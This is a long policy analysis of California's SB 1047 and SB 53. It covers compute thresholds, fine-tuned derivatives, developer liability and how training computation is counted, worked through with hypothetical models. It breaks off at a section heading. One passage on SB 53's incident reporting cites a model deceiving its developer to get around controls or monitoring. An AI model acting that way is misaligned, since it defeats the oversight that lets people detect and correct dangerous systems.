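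Several summaries omit the condition that the model being fine-tuned must already be a covered model. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024) treats any model as new and covered once someone has spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it with over 3×10^25 further operations. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) also omits the condition, and the Assembly committee's analysis refers at one point simply to "an existing model that is fine-tuned". Anyone relying on these would think that the rule also applied to fine-tuned versions of models that were not covered. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* correctly limits the rule to covered models that receive further training.

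The condition creates a sharp cutoff. Suppose two companies each add 4×10^25 operations, one to a base of 1.01×10^26 and the other to a base of 0.99×10^26. Both finished models total about 1.4×10^26 operations. At a compute price of $2 an hour, only the first company has made a new covered model by the fine-tuning route. The second company's model is covered only if the training route adds the two stages together.

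It is unclear whether SB 1047's training route counts later stages of training. The route applies to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, a phrase also used in the executive order, and the bill doesn't specify which stages to include. The main argument against including later stages is that doing so would make the bill's separate 3×10^25 threshold for fine-tuning pointless. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model even slightly would have a model with more than 10^26 operations behind it, so the training route would already cover it. The bill also refers to "initially" training a covered model, and it requires the agency to set an "initial compute threshold" and a separate one for fine-tuning. The section-by-section summary describes a developer as someone who trains a covered model from scratch or fine-tunes an existing one, and Company 2 does neither in model B.

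The structural argument is weaker for models A and B because their later training is not "fine-tuning" as the bill defines it. The definition covers only adjusting the weights of "a trained covered model or covered model derivative" with additional data, so reinforcement learning on a 7×10^25 base is just more training under the bill. Counting it toward 10^26 would not make the fine-tuning threshold pointless, since that threshold would still apply to every base that was already covered. The narrow definition therefore keeps A and B out of the fine-tuning route and removes the best reason for not adding up their stages in the training route.

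Probably no one planned this. Until June the bill defined fine-tuning as further training of any AI model. The Assembly committee narrowed the definition in its proposed text, but its summary of the same proposal still refers to any "trained model". Commentators did not discuss the point directly, though Mowshowitz describes the $100 million as "including your fine-tuning costs", which suggests he would add together all the training one company does. The bill also instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

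On balance, model A probably counts as covered, because one company performs all 1.1×10^26 operations and shouldn't be able to avoid the law by changing its training method partway through. Timing would still have been a problem, since the bill required a developer to have a safety protocol in place before it began to train a covered model. If Company 1 planned both stages from the beginning, it would have needed the protocol before pretraining. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only later, that deadline would already have passed, and the bill set no other. This all assumes a price near $2 an hour. At Heim and Koessler's prices, model A would cost about $77 million and would not be covered under any method of counting.

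Model B probably falls outside the bill at either price because of how the bill defines a developer. A developer is a person who performs the initial training "using a sufficient quantity of computing power and cost", or who fine-tunes a covered model or derivative above the threshold. Company 1 used 7×10^25 operations and Company 2 used 4×10^25, so neither qualifies. Even if B met the definition of a covered model, it would have no developer, and nearly all the bill's duties fell on developers.

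Calvin's explanation of the August amendments supports this reading. He says that because open models may have received an unknown amount of fine-tuning before their release, the amendments make clear that nobody has obligations unless they do the full threshold amount themselves. He is discussing the fine-tuning threshold, but the reasoning fits B equally well. Calvin also expected the common law to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. The bill required courts to look past the corporate structure of affiliated companies if they had set up that structure to avoid liability. Neither safeguard would apply to two unconnected companies like those in B.

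### Models that started from a covered base

The fine-tuning route was written for cases like Model D. Its base model was trained with 2×10^26 operations and costs well over $100 million at either $2 an hour or Heim and Koessler's prices. Company 2 adds 4×10^25 operations, costing $56 million or $28 million respectively. It would therefore be the developer of a new covered model and would have to meet the bill's requirements before starting the work. Company 2 downloads an unmodified copy of the base model, which the bill defines as a "covered model derivative". This could have caused confusion, but the bill's definition of a developer expressly includes someone who fine-tunes a derivative.

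The result would change if two companies each did half of D's later training. Each would add 2×10^25 operations, and on Calvin's account neither would be a developer, even though the final model would be the same. If one company did both halves, the natural reading would be to add them together, but the bill had no rule for separate runs.

Model C's 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so C would have remained a derivative of Company 1's model. Model E is below both thresholds of the training route. Training a student on a teacher's outputs also doesn't count as fine-tuning the teacher, because it doesn't adjust the teacher's weights. Model F has only 5×10^25 operations, and no amount of reasoning or software added afterwards would have made it a covered model.

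### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

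Newsom was right about the bill's coverage. Models E and F would have been exempt whatever they could do, and the agency could not have changed this by regulation because the $100 million floor would still have excluded small models. The February version would have partly met his objection, since it applied to any model expected to perform like a large one. But the legislature had removed that test to limit the bill to companies with large budgets. Restoring it would have extended the duties to more companies, including smaller ones, and Newsom's message also warned against holding back innovation.

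In his statement on the veto, Wiener said that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that the veto left companies building extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. This answers the veto better than it answers the objection about small models. The Assembly committee's analysis defends the bill's focus on size more directly. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and the bill was aimed at models trained with roughly ten times as much compute as any that then existed. That is a reasonable place to start regulating if danger grows mainly with training compute, but much less so if developers can cheaply add dangerous abilities to smaller models.

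## SB 1047: who answered for copies and lightly modified versions

A company that fine-tuned a covered model too lightly to create a new one would have had no duties under SB 1047. The original developer would have been responsible for the modified model, because most of its duties extended to "covered model derivatives". Much of the debate over the bill was about this arrangement, since a developer that releases its weights cannot control what other people do with them.

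### The four kinds of derivative

The California Legislature's enrolled text lists four kinds of derivative, starting with an unmodified copy of a covered model. It includes copies because of a loophole in earlier drafts. Until June 2024, the draft exempted derivatives from most of its requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

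A copy is also a derivative if someone has changed it after training by means other than fine-tuning. Under the bill, fine-tuning requires additional data, whereas a "post-training modification" can change the model's capabilities by any means. The bill's examples include giving the model tools and removing its safeguards. Merging a covered model's weights with another model's would probably also count as a modification other than fine-tuning, because it involves no new data.

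The bill lists copies combined with other software as a separate kind of derivative, although it also counts combining a model with software as a post-training modification. A covered model connected to a coding harness would therefore fit both categories. The overlap doesn't change the developer's duties, which are the same for every kind of derivative.

The law-firm summaries disagree about the compute threshold for fine-tuned copies. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, describes them as copies fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations. Foley & Lardner (2024), summarising the July version, puts them below that number, and Pillsbury (2024) gives no number. The enrolled text matches Foley & Lardner's summary, limiting the category to fine-tuning "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations. Covington seems to have taken its figure from the definition of a new covered model.

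### A misplaced $10 million

The enrolled text also sets a cost condition for these fine-tuned copies, and the condition appears to be backwards. Read literally, the text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, only runs of roughly 7×10^24 to 3×10^25 operations would meet both conditions. Smaller runs would cost too little to qualify, including Model C's fine-tuning, at about $1.4 million, and almost any fine-tuning by a university or a startup.

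Cheaper computing would have made this problem worse. Mowshowitz expected 3×10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027, and at that price no fine-tuned copy could have met both conditions.

This was almost certainly a drafting error. The Assembly committee's June text defined fine-tuned derivatives by computing operations alone. In August, the legislature added the $10 million condition, in the same words, to the definitions of both a new covered model and a derivative. The condition makes sense as an extra requirement for a new covered model. But the derivative category was supposed to include whatever didn't meet those requirements, so it should have covered runs that cost $10 million or less.

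Supporters of the bill read it that way. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer stayed responsible for any fine-tune below either the dollar floor or the operation count. A court might well have agreed, given the instruction to interpret the bill liberally, but it would have had to read "exceeds" to mean nearly the opposite.

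Even on the literal reading, the original developer would still have had some responsibility for cheap fine-tuning. The developer had to consider post-training modifications of any cost in its tests, and the bill's definition of critical harm included harm that the covered model "materially enabled". If someone spent $1 million turning a released base model into a weapons adviser, the Attorney General could still have argued that the base model had enabled the harm. For model C, the error therefore changes the legal argument more than the likely result.

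### What the original developer owed

Before training a covered model, the developer had to have a safety and security protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to explain in detail how the tests assessed the risks of later modification and addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model.

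An earlier draft required developers to account for outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. The Assembly committee removed that standard, and the enrolled text let developers decide which modifications to try. For example, a developer could have fine-tuned its own model to stop refusing requests, connected it to laboratory software, and tested how much it helped with making a pathogen.

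Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to add safeguards against such harm by the model or its derivatives. If either still posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not release the model. Release was the decisive point for an open-weight model, because the developer could not take the weights back afterwards.

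Several other duties applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", but the bill does not define control. Company 1 would presumably control a version that a customer fine-tuned on Company 1's servers, but not one that Company 2 made from downloaded weights.

| Duty of the original developer | Derivatives it controls | Derivatives that others control |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised access and unsafe modification | Yes | No |
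| Be able to shut them down | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | No |
| Test for the risks of later modification | Yes | Yes, in advance |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable care that harm can be traced to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules, but could seek a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training the covered model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the base of models C and D, at $2 an hour, those limits are about $28 million and $84 million. The developer could also owe damages. Company 1 could not have used its licence to avoid this liability, because the bill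 voided contract terms that shifted liability to people in exchange for using a developer's product.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gives the example of a malicious actor who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model had made no difference.

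### Company 2's duties in models C and D

In model C, Company 2 had no duties under the bill, such as testing its version, writing a protocol or reporting an incident, even if it had deliberately removed the base model's safeguards. Company 1 had to anticipate that kind of modification before it released the weights. If disaster followed, a court would have to decide whether Company 1 had taken reasonable care and whether its release had materially enabled the harm.

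Company 2 would still have been subject to ordinary law, which the bill left in place. As Wiener (2024) pointed out in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, California already required everyone to take reasonable care not to cause injury or property damage, whatever the size of their model. But a negligence suit usually comes after the harm, whereas SB 1047 required testing and planning beforehand, and for model C only Company 1 had those duties.

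In model D, Company 2 is the developer of a new covered model, so the duties to test and plan fall on it. The Assembly committee said responsibility would switch to the company that did the fine-tuning. Writing for Encode Justice, another sponsor, Gandhi said in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility would rest on the fine-tuner "and not on the original developer" once the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

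Gandhi's version leaves out the operation threshold. A company that spent $30 million on fine-tuning at $2 an hour would still be below it, so Company 1, not the company that did the fine-tuning, would be responsible for the result.

The switch was also less complete than the sponsors suggested. Model D no longer counted as a derivative of the base, so Company 1's duties for derivatives did not apply to it. But no clause released Company 1 from responsibility for harm that the base itself materially enabled. If the base already had a dangerous capability and Company 2's training merely uncovered it, the Attorney General could plausibly have pursued both companies.

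If two unconnected companies split D's later training so that neither is a developer, the finished copy has still received 4×10^25 operations of fine-tuning in total, which is more than a derivative may have. Counted that way, Company 1's duties for derivatives would not apply either. Counting each run separately would be more sensible, because the model would remain a derivative and Company 1 would remain responsible, but the bill doesn't specify how to count.

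### The dispute over open weights

Opponents objected that nobody can foresee what strangers will do with released weights. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Anjney Midha warned that developers would be liable for how other people used or modified their models. The startup investor Y Combinator argued, in a letter quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who misuse a model.

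A joint letter of 8 August from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software and models, compared a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. The letter singled out the requirement to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance of safety, especially for derivatives. Andrew Ng similarly argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that leading researchers disagreed about how to protect models against unsafe modification, so an ordinary team could hardly know what the law considered appropriate.

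Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter on the House Science Committee's website (2024), predicted that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models, and that smaller companies would then lose access to models they could not afford to build. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, worried that lighter treatment for derivatives would encourage companies to build on the largest existing models instead of training new ones.

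The word-processor comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bill covered only mass casualties and similarly grave harm, and only where the model had made a material difference. The objection about testing is much stronger. Before releasing the base of models C and D, Company 1 would have had to consider fine-tuning with up to 3×10^25 operations. One trial run of that size would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, and an outsider might train the model to do countless things. Company 1 could only have run much smaller trials and guessed at the rest.

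Wiener first responded in an open letter in May 2024, saying that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements. He said the duties would fall on the developer of the original model, and only if that model was more powerful than any then in existence. He also promised to reconsider the definition of a derivative. In July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) added that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. This was a fair reply to the claim that liability for AI models was new, but it did not help developers work out which modifications to test for.

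The legislature dealt with the shutdown duty more fully. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* had objected to an early version that required developers to be able to halt every derivative, including copies that other people had downloaded. The 5 June draft limited the duty to computers in the custody of the original developer or a cluster operator, as Mowshowitz noted at the time. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee limited it to derivatives the developer controlled, and the enrolled text applies the same limit to the covered model itself. Lofgren's August letter still warned that developers could "pull the plug" on products built by others, but by then the duty no longer covered derivatives in other people's hands.

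Mowshowitz supported the bill, but he saw this as a special exemption for open models, since developers of closed models had to keep the ability to shut them down. He also pointed out that the exemption did not reduce the danger, because no one would be able to stop an open model if it ever had to be stopped.

The amendments of 15 August, a week after the Mozilla letter, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. They also removed the penalty of perjury that had alarmed Ng, and added the rule that a developer was responsible only for harm it had caused or materially enabled. Under these changes, a developer had to act as a careful developer would, but did not have to foresee every misuse. The duty to test for later modification remained, however, and no one could know in advance how much testing a court would consider enough.

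### Copies of models that were not covered

Under SB 1047, every kind of derivative starts with a covered model, and there were probably no covered models when the legislature passed the bill. Foley & Lardner identified Gemini Ultra's training run as the largest at the time, at an estimated 5×10^25 operations, which is below the bill's threshold. The tens of thousands of modified Llama models on Hugging Face were therefore not derivatives in the bill's sense, and the bill would not have made Meta or the people who modified them responsible for their safety.

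No company would have answered for Model B either. Company 2 would not have been its developer, and Company 1 would have had no duty to consider what others might do with the weights, because the base model was not covered. Company 1 would have answered for Model C, even though C received only a fortieth as much later training as B.

Model F fits the description of a model combined with other software, but it is not a derivative because the underlying model used only 5×10^25 operations. Model E is not a derivative either, even though its teacher is large enough to be covered, because every kind of derivative is a copy and a student trained on a teacher's outputs has its own weights. A company could therefore pass on some of a covered model's abilities without creating a derivative.

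One whistleblower provision would have barred the developer of a covered model from stopping employees from warning the Attorney General about a dangerous AI model of any size, even one that was neither covered nor a derivative. An employee of Company 2 in model B would have had that protection only if the company had also developed a covered model.

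## SB 53: which computation is added together

SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047 and the executive order, it states which stages of training count toward the threshold. It has no minimum training cost and no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### The definition of a frontier model

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes computing for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

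SB 53 counts computation cumulatively, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reads it that way in *California's SB 53*. A developer cannot restart the count by changing its training method or by saving the weights and calling the next stage a new run. The Commerce Department's draft regulation left open whether a developer could do so.

The total covers the operations used to produce a single model, including those used to train its base model. Suppose a company takes a base model trained with 7×10^25 operations and makes ten specialised versions, using 4×10^24 operations for each. The company has used 1.1×10^26 operations in all, but each version's total is only 7.4×10^25, so none of them is a frontier model. If the company had applied the same ten rounds of training one after another to one model, that model would be a frontier model.

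Under SB 53, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Unlike the executive order, the law has no lower threshold for models trained on biological data, so a tool trained only on protein sequences would probably be exempt at any size.

SB 53 has no cost test, so falling compute prices do not shrink its coverage, as they would have under SB 1047. In September 2025, legislative staff were still quoting a Chamber of Progress letter that criticised a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although the bill had no such threshold.

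### How the counting sentence entered the bill

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Senator Wiener turned it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, drawing on a report by a working group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called the bill "a work in progress". The text of 8 July applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations and did not mention later training.

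The counting sentence first appears in amendments attached to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee approved the bill 9–0 that day, and the Assembly amended the text the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The committee's analysis discusses most of the July amendments at length, including a new revenue test, but gives no reason for the counting sentence. By elimination, that sentence is one of what the committee calls "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". If so, the drafters may have thought that "trained using" already included later training. That would somewhat support the cumulative reading of the executive order and SB 1047, which use the same phrase, but an unexplained amendment to a later bill is weak evidence.

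The committee quotes a passage from the working group's report that comes closest to explaining the amendment, but does not connect the two in its analysis. The group thought that training compute worked best as an easy first filter, and it advised policymakers to watch for rapid changes in how developers divide their compute. By mid-2025, reasoning models had made post-training a larger share of the total, so a threshold that ignored it would have become less accurate.

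Under the July text, a company with one model above 10^26 also had to publish reports on its smaller foundation models, unless its safety protocol excluded them as posing no material catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's floor analysis of 2 September, *SB 53* (2025), still describes a bill about "large developers". Three days later, the Assembly created the category of frontier model and based most of the law's duties on it. The committee's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The compute count now determines which of a company's models the law covers, as well as which companies.

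Between July and the final text, legislators also added the words "the developer applies" to the counting sentence. These words matter when one company further trains another's model, but the published analyses do not explain them either. The September committee analysis paraphrases the definition of a frontier model without mentioning later training, and describes SB 1047's threshold as a number of operations "per second". The California Legislature's floor analysis of the final text and the last Senate analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), describe the bill as applying to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations. Both quote Wiener's office as saying that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power that the September amendments had removed.

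The committee held another hearing on 11 September because the bill had changed so much. Its chair limited each side to two witnesses with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. A court interpreting the counting sentence will have to rely mostly on its wording.

### When model A becomes a frontier model

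Model A is the clearest case because SB 53 explicitly counts computation used for reinforcement learning. The model's total passes 10^26 operations three quarters of the way through that stage, as it does under the cumulative reading of the executive order.

Suppose Company 1 uses 16,384 H100 chips, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, and runs them at a constant 40 percent of peak speed. The chips would perform about 5.6×10^23 operations a day.

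| Point in training | Running total | Duties for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends, about day 125 | 7×10^25 | None, unless Company 1 already plans to pass 10^26 |
| Threshold passed, about day 179 | 10^26 | Report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Reinforcement learning ends, about day 196 | 1.1×10^26 | The same |
| Release | 1.1×10^26 | Publish a transparency report |

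Passing the threshold has little immediate effect unless there is a critical safety incident. One example, which could happen during training, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From day 179, Company 1 would have 15 days after discovering such an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives were in imminent danger. On day 170, the law would only have encouraged it to report.

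Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their frontier models. Normally every three months, they must send summaries to the state of any assessments of the risks from using these models internally. These duties could apply to model A for months before anyone outside the company used it.

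The date Company 1's duties begin is less certain if it planned both stages from the beginning. The law's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute, which implies that a model can be a frontier model while its total is still below 10^26. On that reading, Company 1 would have had to report incidents during pretraining too. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after day 125, its duties would begin with that decision at the earliest.

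SB 1047 was poorly suited to late decisions to train a model further, because it required a safety protocol before training began. Under SB 53, Company 1 can decide on more training at any time and still comply, because its transparency report is due only when it releases the model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. A large developer that fails to publish a report faces a penalty of at most $1 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, that penalty is less than 1 percent of the $154 million that model A's computing would cost.

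### What the count leaves open

The law doesn't define "material", and it is unclear which words the term qualifies. It may apply only to "other" modifications, in which case all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, however small. Or "other" may imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count only when they are material. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9.9×10^25 operations, then applies twenty updates of 10^23 operations each. The updates bring the total to 1.01×10^26, but each is only about 0.1% of the base, so under the second reading the developer could call every one immaterial. The first reading is better because the text refers to "any" fine-tuning, and because the second would let a developer stay below the threshold by dividing its training into small pieces.

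Computation spent producing training data is a bigger problem, and it affects even model A. The totals for the test models include the computation for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If those attempts used at least a quarter of model A's reinforcement learning compute, and the developer counted only the updates to the weights, model A's total would not exceed 10^26. Leaving out the attempts would be hard to defend, because the law counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning requires attempts.

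SB 53 is much less clear about how to count synthetic data that a developer generates before training starts. Suppose a company uses an older model with 400 billion parameters to write ten trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × (4×10^11) × 10^13 = 8×10^24 operations. If the company then trains a new model on the text using 9.5×10^25 operations, counting the data generation raises the total to 1.03×10^26. "Computing for the original training run" could include preparing the data for that run. But the main definition covers computing power used to train the model, and writing text with a different model is not training. Erben and colleagues would exclude such data if other developers could reuse it, but their advice concerned European law, and SB 53 contains no similar test.

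Abandoned training is simpler in most cases. If a developer gives up on a model after 6×10^25 operations and starts again from random weights, the first attempt is not part of the second model's training. Partial restarts are harder, because a developer might reach 8×10^25 operations, find that the model has become unstable, return to the copy it saved at 6×10^25 and continue from there to 9.5×10^25. It has then performed 1.15×10^26 operations, including the 2×10^25 it discarded. The discarded operations were arguably still computing for the original training run, but excluding them fits the definition better because they did not contribute to the final weights. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance also leaves out abandoned versions.

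A merged model combines more than one line of training, but the law refers to "a" preceding model and "the" original run. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a 7×10^25 base, using 2×10^25 operations on each, and then averages their weights. Counting the base once and both rounds of fine-tuning gives 1.1×10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. Counting only one branch gives 9×10^25, which is below it. The second branch should probably count, since the merged weights reflect both rounds of training, but the singular wording gives a developer an argument for the lower figure.

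In distillation, the computation used to train the teacher almost certainly does not count. Model E's teacher was trained with 2×10^26 operations, but E has its own weights, so it is not a modified version of a preceding model. Counting the computation used to generate the teacher's answers would not change the result. A teacher with 400 billion parameters would have to generate nearly 120 trillion tokens to bring E from 5×10^24 operations up to 10^26, more than seven times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

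The answer might be different if the developer made the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest. The student would then contain some of the teacher's weights, so the teacher would be a preceding foundation model in the ordinary sense. If the same developer trained both, all 2×10^26 operations could count. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one started from random weights and the other from a trimmed copy of the teacher.

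### Why long reasoning and tools do not count

Model F's total stays at 5×10^25 operations no matter how long it reasons or how many people use it. The definition refers to the computing used to train the model, and answering a question does not train it. If the developer collected F's reasoning and trained the model on it, that further training would count.

Connecting F to a browser and a code editor is probably not a "material modification" under SB 53. The phrase follows "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning", and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering similar things. SB 53 mentions combining a model with other software in its definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, but not in its rule for counting computation. The opposing argument is that tools can improve a model a great deal, and that SB 1047 included them in its definition of a post-training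 modification. Even if tools were a material modification, only the computation used to make the modification would count, and writing a program that gives a model access to a browser takes almost none.

The September amendments widened this gap. If F's developer also had a model above 10^26, the July text would have required the company to report on F or explain why it posed no material catastrophic risk. Under the enacted law, having the larger model creates no such duty. The legislature knew it was leaving such models out. It acknowledged in its findings that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

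### Substantially modified versions

A different rule applies to updates. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially" or set a number of operations that counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish these reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what standard they use.

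The better reading of this rule is that a minor update to a frontier model needs no new report. Suppose that Company 1 releases model A and then fine-tunes it with another 10^24 operations. The updated version's total is 1.11×10^26 operations, so it meets the definition of a frontier model by itself. If that made it a "new" frontier model, the company would owe a report after even the smallest update, and the words about substantial modification would be unnecessary.

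A modification can be substantial without adding much to the compute count. If Company 1 let model A reason for ten times as long, or gave it tools that made it far better at finding software vulnerabilities, the model's operation total would not change. The result could still be a substantially modified version, and a framework based only on training compute would be a poor guide to the risks the law addresses. So the law may require a report for an improvement to model A but not for the same improvement to model F, because F has never passed 10^26 operations.

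The reverse can happen to a model just below the threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations, then uses 2×10^24 more to improve it slightly. The total is now 1.01×10^26, so the developer has a new frontier model and must produce a report, even though users may hardly notice the difference. The developer could not argue that the change was insubstantial, because there was no existing frontier model to modify.

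The Chamber of Progress objected that publishing detailed reports on modified models could reveal business strategies and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The final law lets developers redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe what they removed and why. They can also put the required information in the model card or system card that many already publish with a new model. An extra report is therefore a fairly small burden, especially for a company without large revenues. The law's bigger weakness is that large developers choose their own standard for deciding when to write a report.

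### The state's review of the definitions

The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the department can only advise, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature would have to adopt any change.

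Some of the factors the department must consider are hard to reconcile with counting every stage of training. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible whether the law will apply to them, but a company that adds reinforcement learning late cannot know its final total when pretraining begins. The definitions should also be simple and possible for outsiders to check, and outsiders can estimate pretraining compute more easily than later training, for which most developers publish no breakdown. Counting only pretraining would do better on these factors, but it would exclude model A and become less accurate as post-training grew. Clear rules for synthetic data, partial restarts and merged models would make the existing count easier to apply without these drawbacks.

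The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal rule that counted each run separately could therefore lead the department to recommend that California do the same.

The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. Its page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the definitions and the factors but does not explain how to count computation. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's tracking page for the review, listed no completed report as of August 2026. No official guidance or enforcement action appears to have settled the open questions about the count. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law, still treats which companies to cover as California's choice.

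Governor Newsom proposed much broader changes on 18 November 2026. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends allowing the state to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement does not mention changing the 10^26 threshold or what counts toward it.

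They could still make the count less important. If the baseline standards applied to all AI companies, the developers of models E and F would have to meet them even though their models' totals are far below 10^26. The announcement does not define "AI company", however. Testing throughout training would also have to begin before a model's final total was known. For model A, a requirement that started only when the total passed 10^26 would miss all of the pretraining and most of the reinforcement learning. The state would therefore need to use the developer's planned total or a different test.

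## SB 53: whose computation counts

SB 53 places its duties on "frontier developers" and applies one test to the model and another to the company. A model can therefore pass 10^26 operations without anyone counting as its frontier developer. This is probably the result for model B, but it depends on whether a company that further trains someone else's model must count only its own operations or also those of the previous company.

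### The test for the company

The enacted text of SB 53 on AGORA defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to meet "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model.

All of that computing has to go into the same model. A company that trains three separate models with 5×10^25 operations each is not a frontier developer, although it has used 1.5×10^26 in total. Whether the company owns or rents the chips presumably makes no difference.

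The phrase "the technical specifications" is ambiguous. It may mean only the number, 10^26, so that a company meets the specifications only if the company itself uses more than 10^26 operations on the model (the own-compute reading). Or it may also cover the law's sentence on how to count, which includes "the original training run" in a model's total, with no mention of who carried it out. A company that modifies a model would then have to count the operations used by the company that built it (the inherited-compute reading).

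The wording favours counting only the computing power a developer used itself. SB 53 requires that "the person" has used the computing power, and Company 2 used only 4×10^25 operations on model B. Company 1 had used the rest before Company 2 downloaded the weights. Counting inherited operations would also make the words "has used" almost redundant, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically meet the condition.

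The own-compute reading is better, but not clearly enough for a company's lawyers to ignore the alternative, under which inherited operations also count. The condition refers to the whole definition of a frontier model, including the counting sentence, and not just to the paragraph with the number in it. The counting sentence covers modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which describes a company working on someone else's model at least as well as one working on its own. The condition would also still have a purpose if inherited operations counted, because "intends to use" is needed to settle when an unfinished model brings its developer under the law. But that purpose doesn't explain "has used", and a rule for adding up a model's operations doesn't make Company 2 the user of chips that Company 1 ran.

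### What the drafting history and the commentary add

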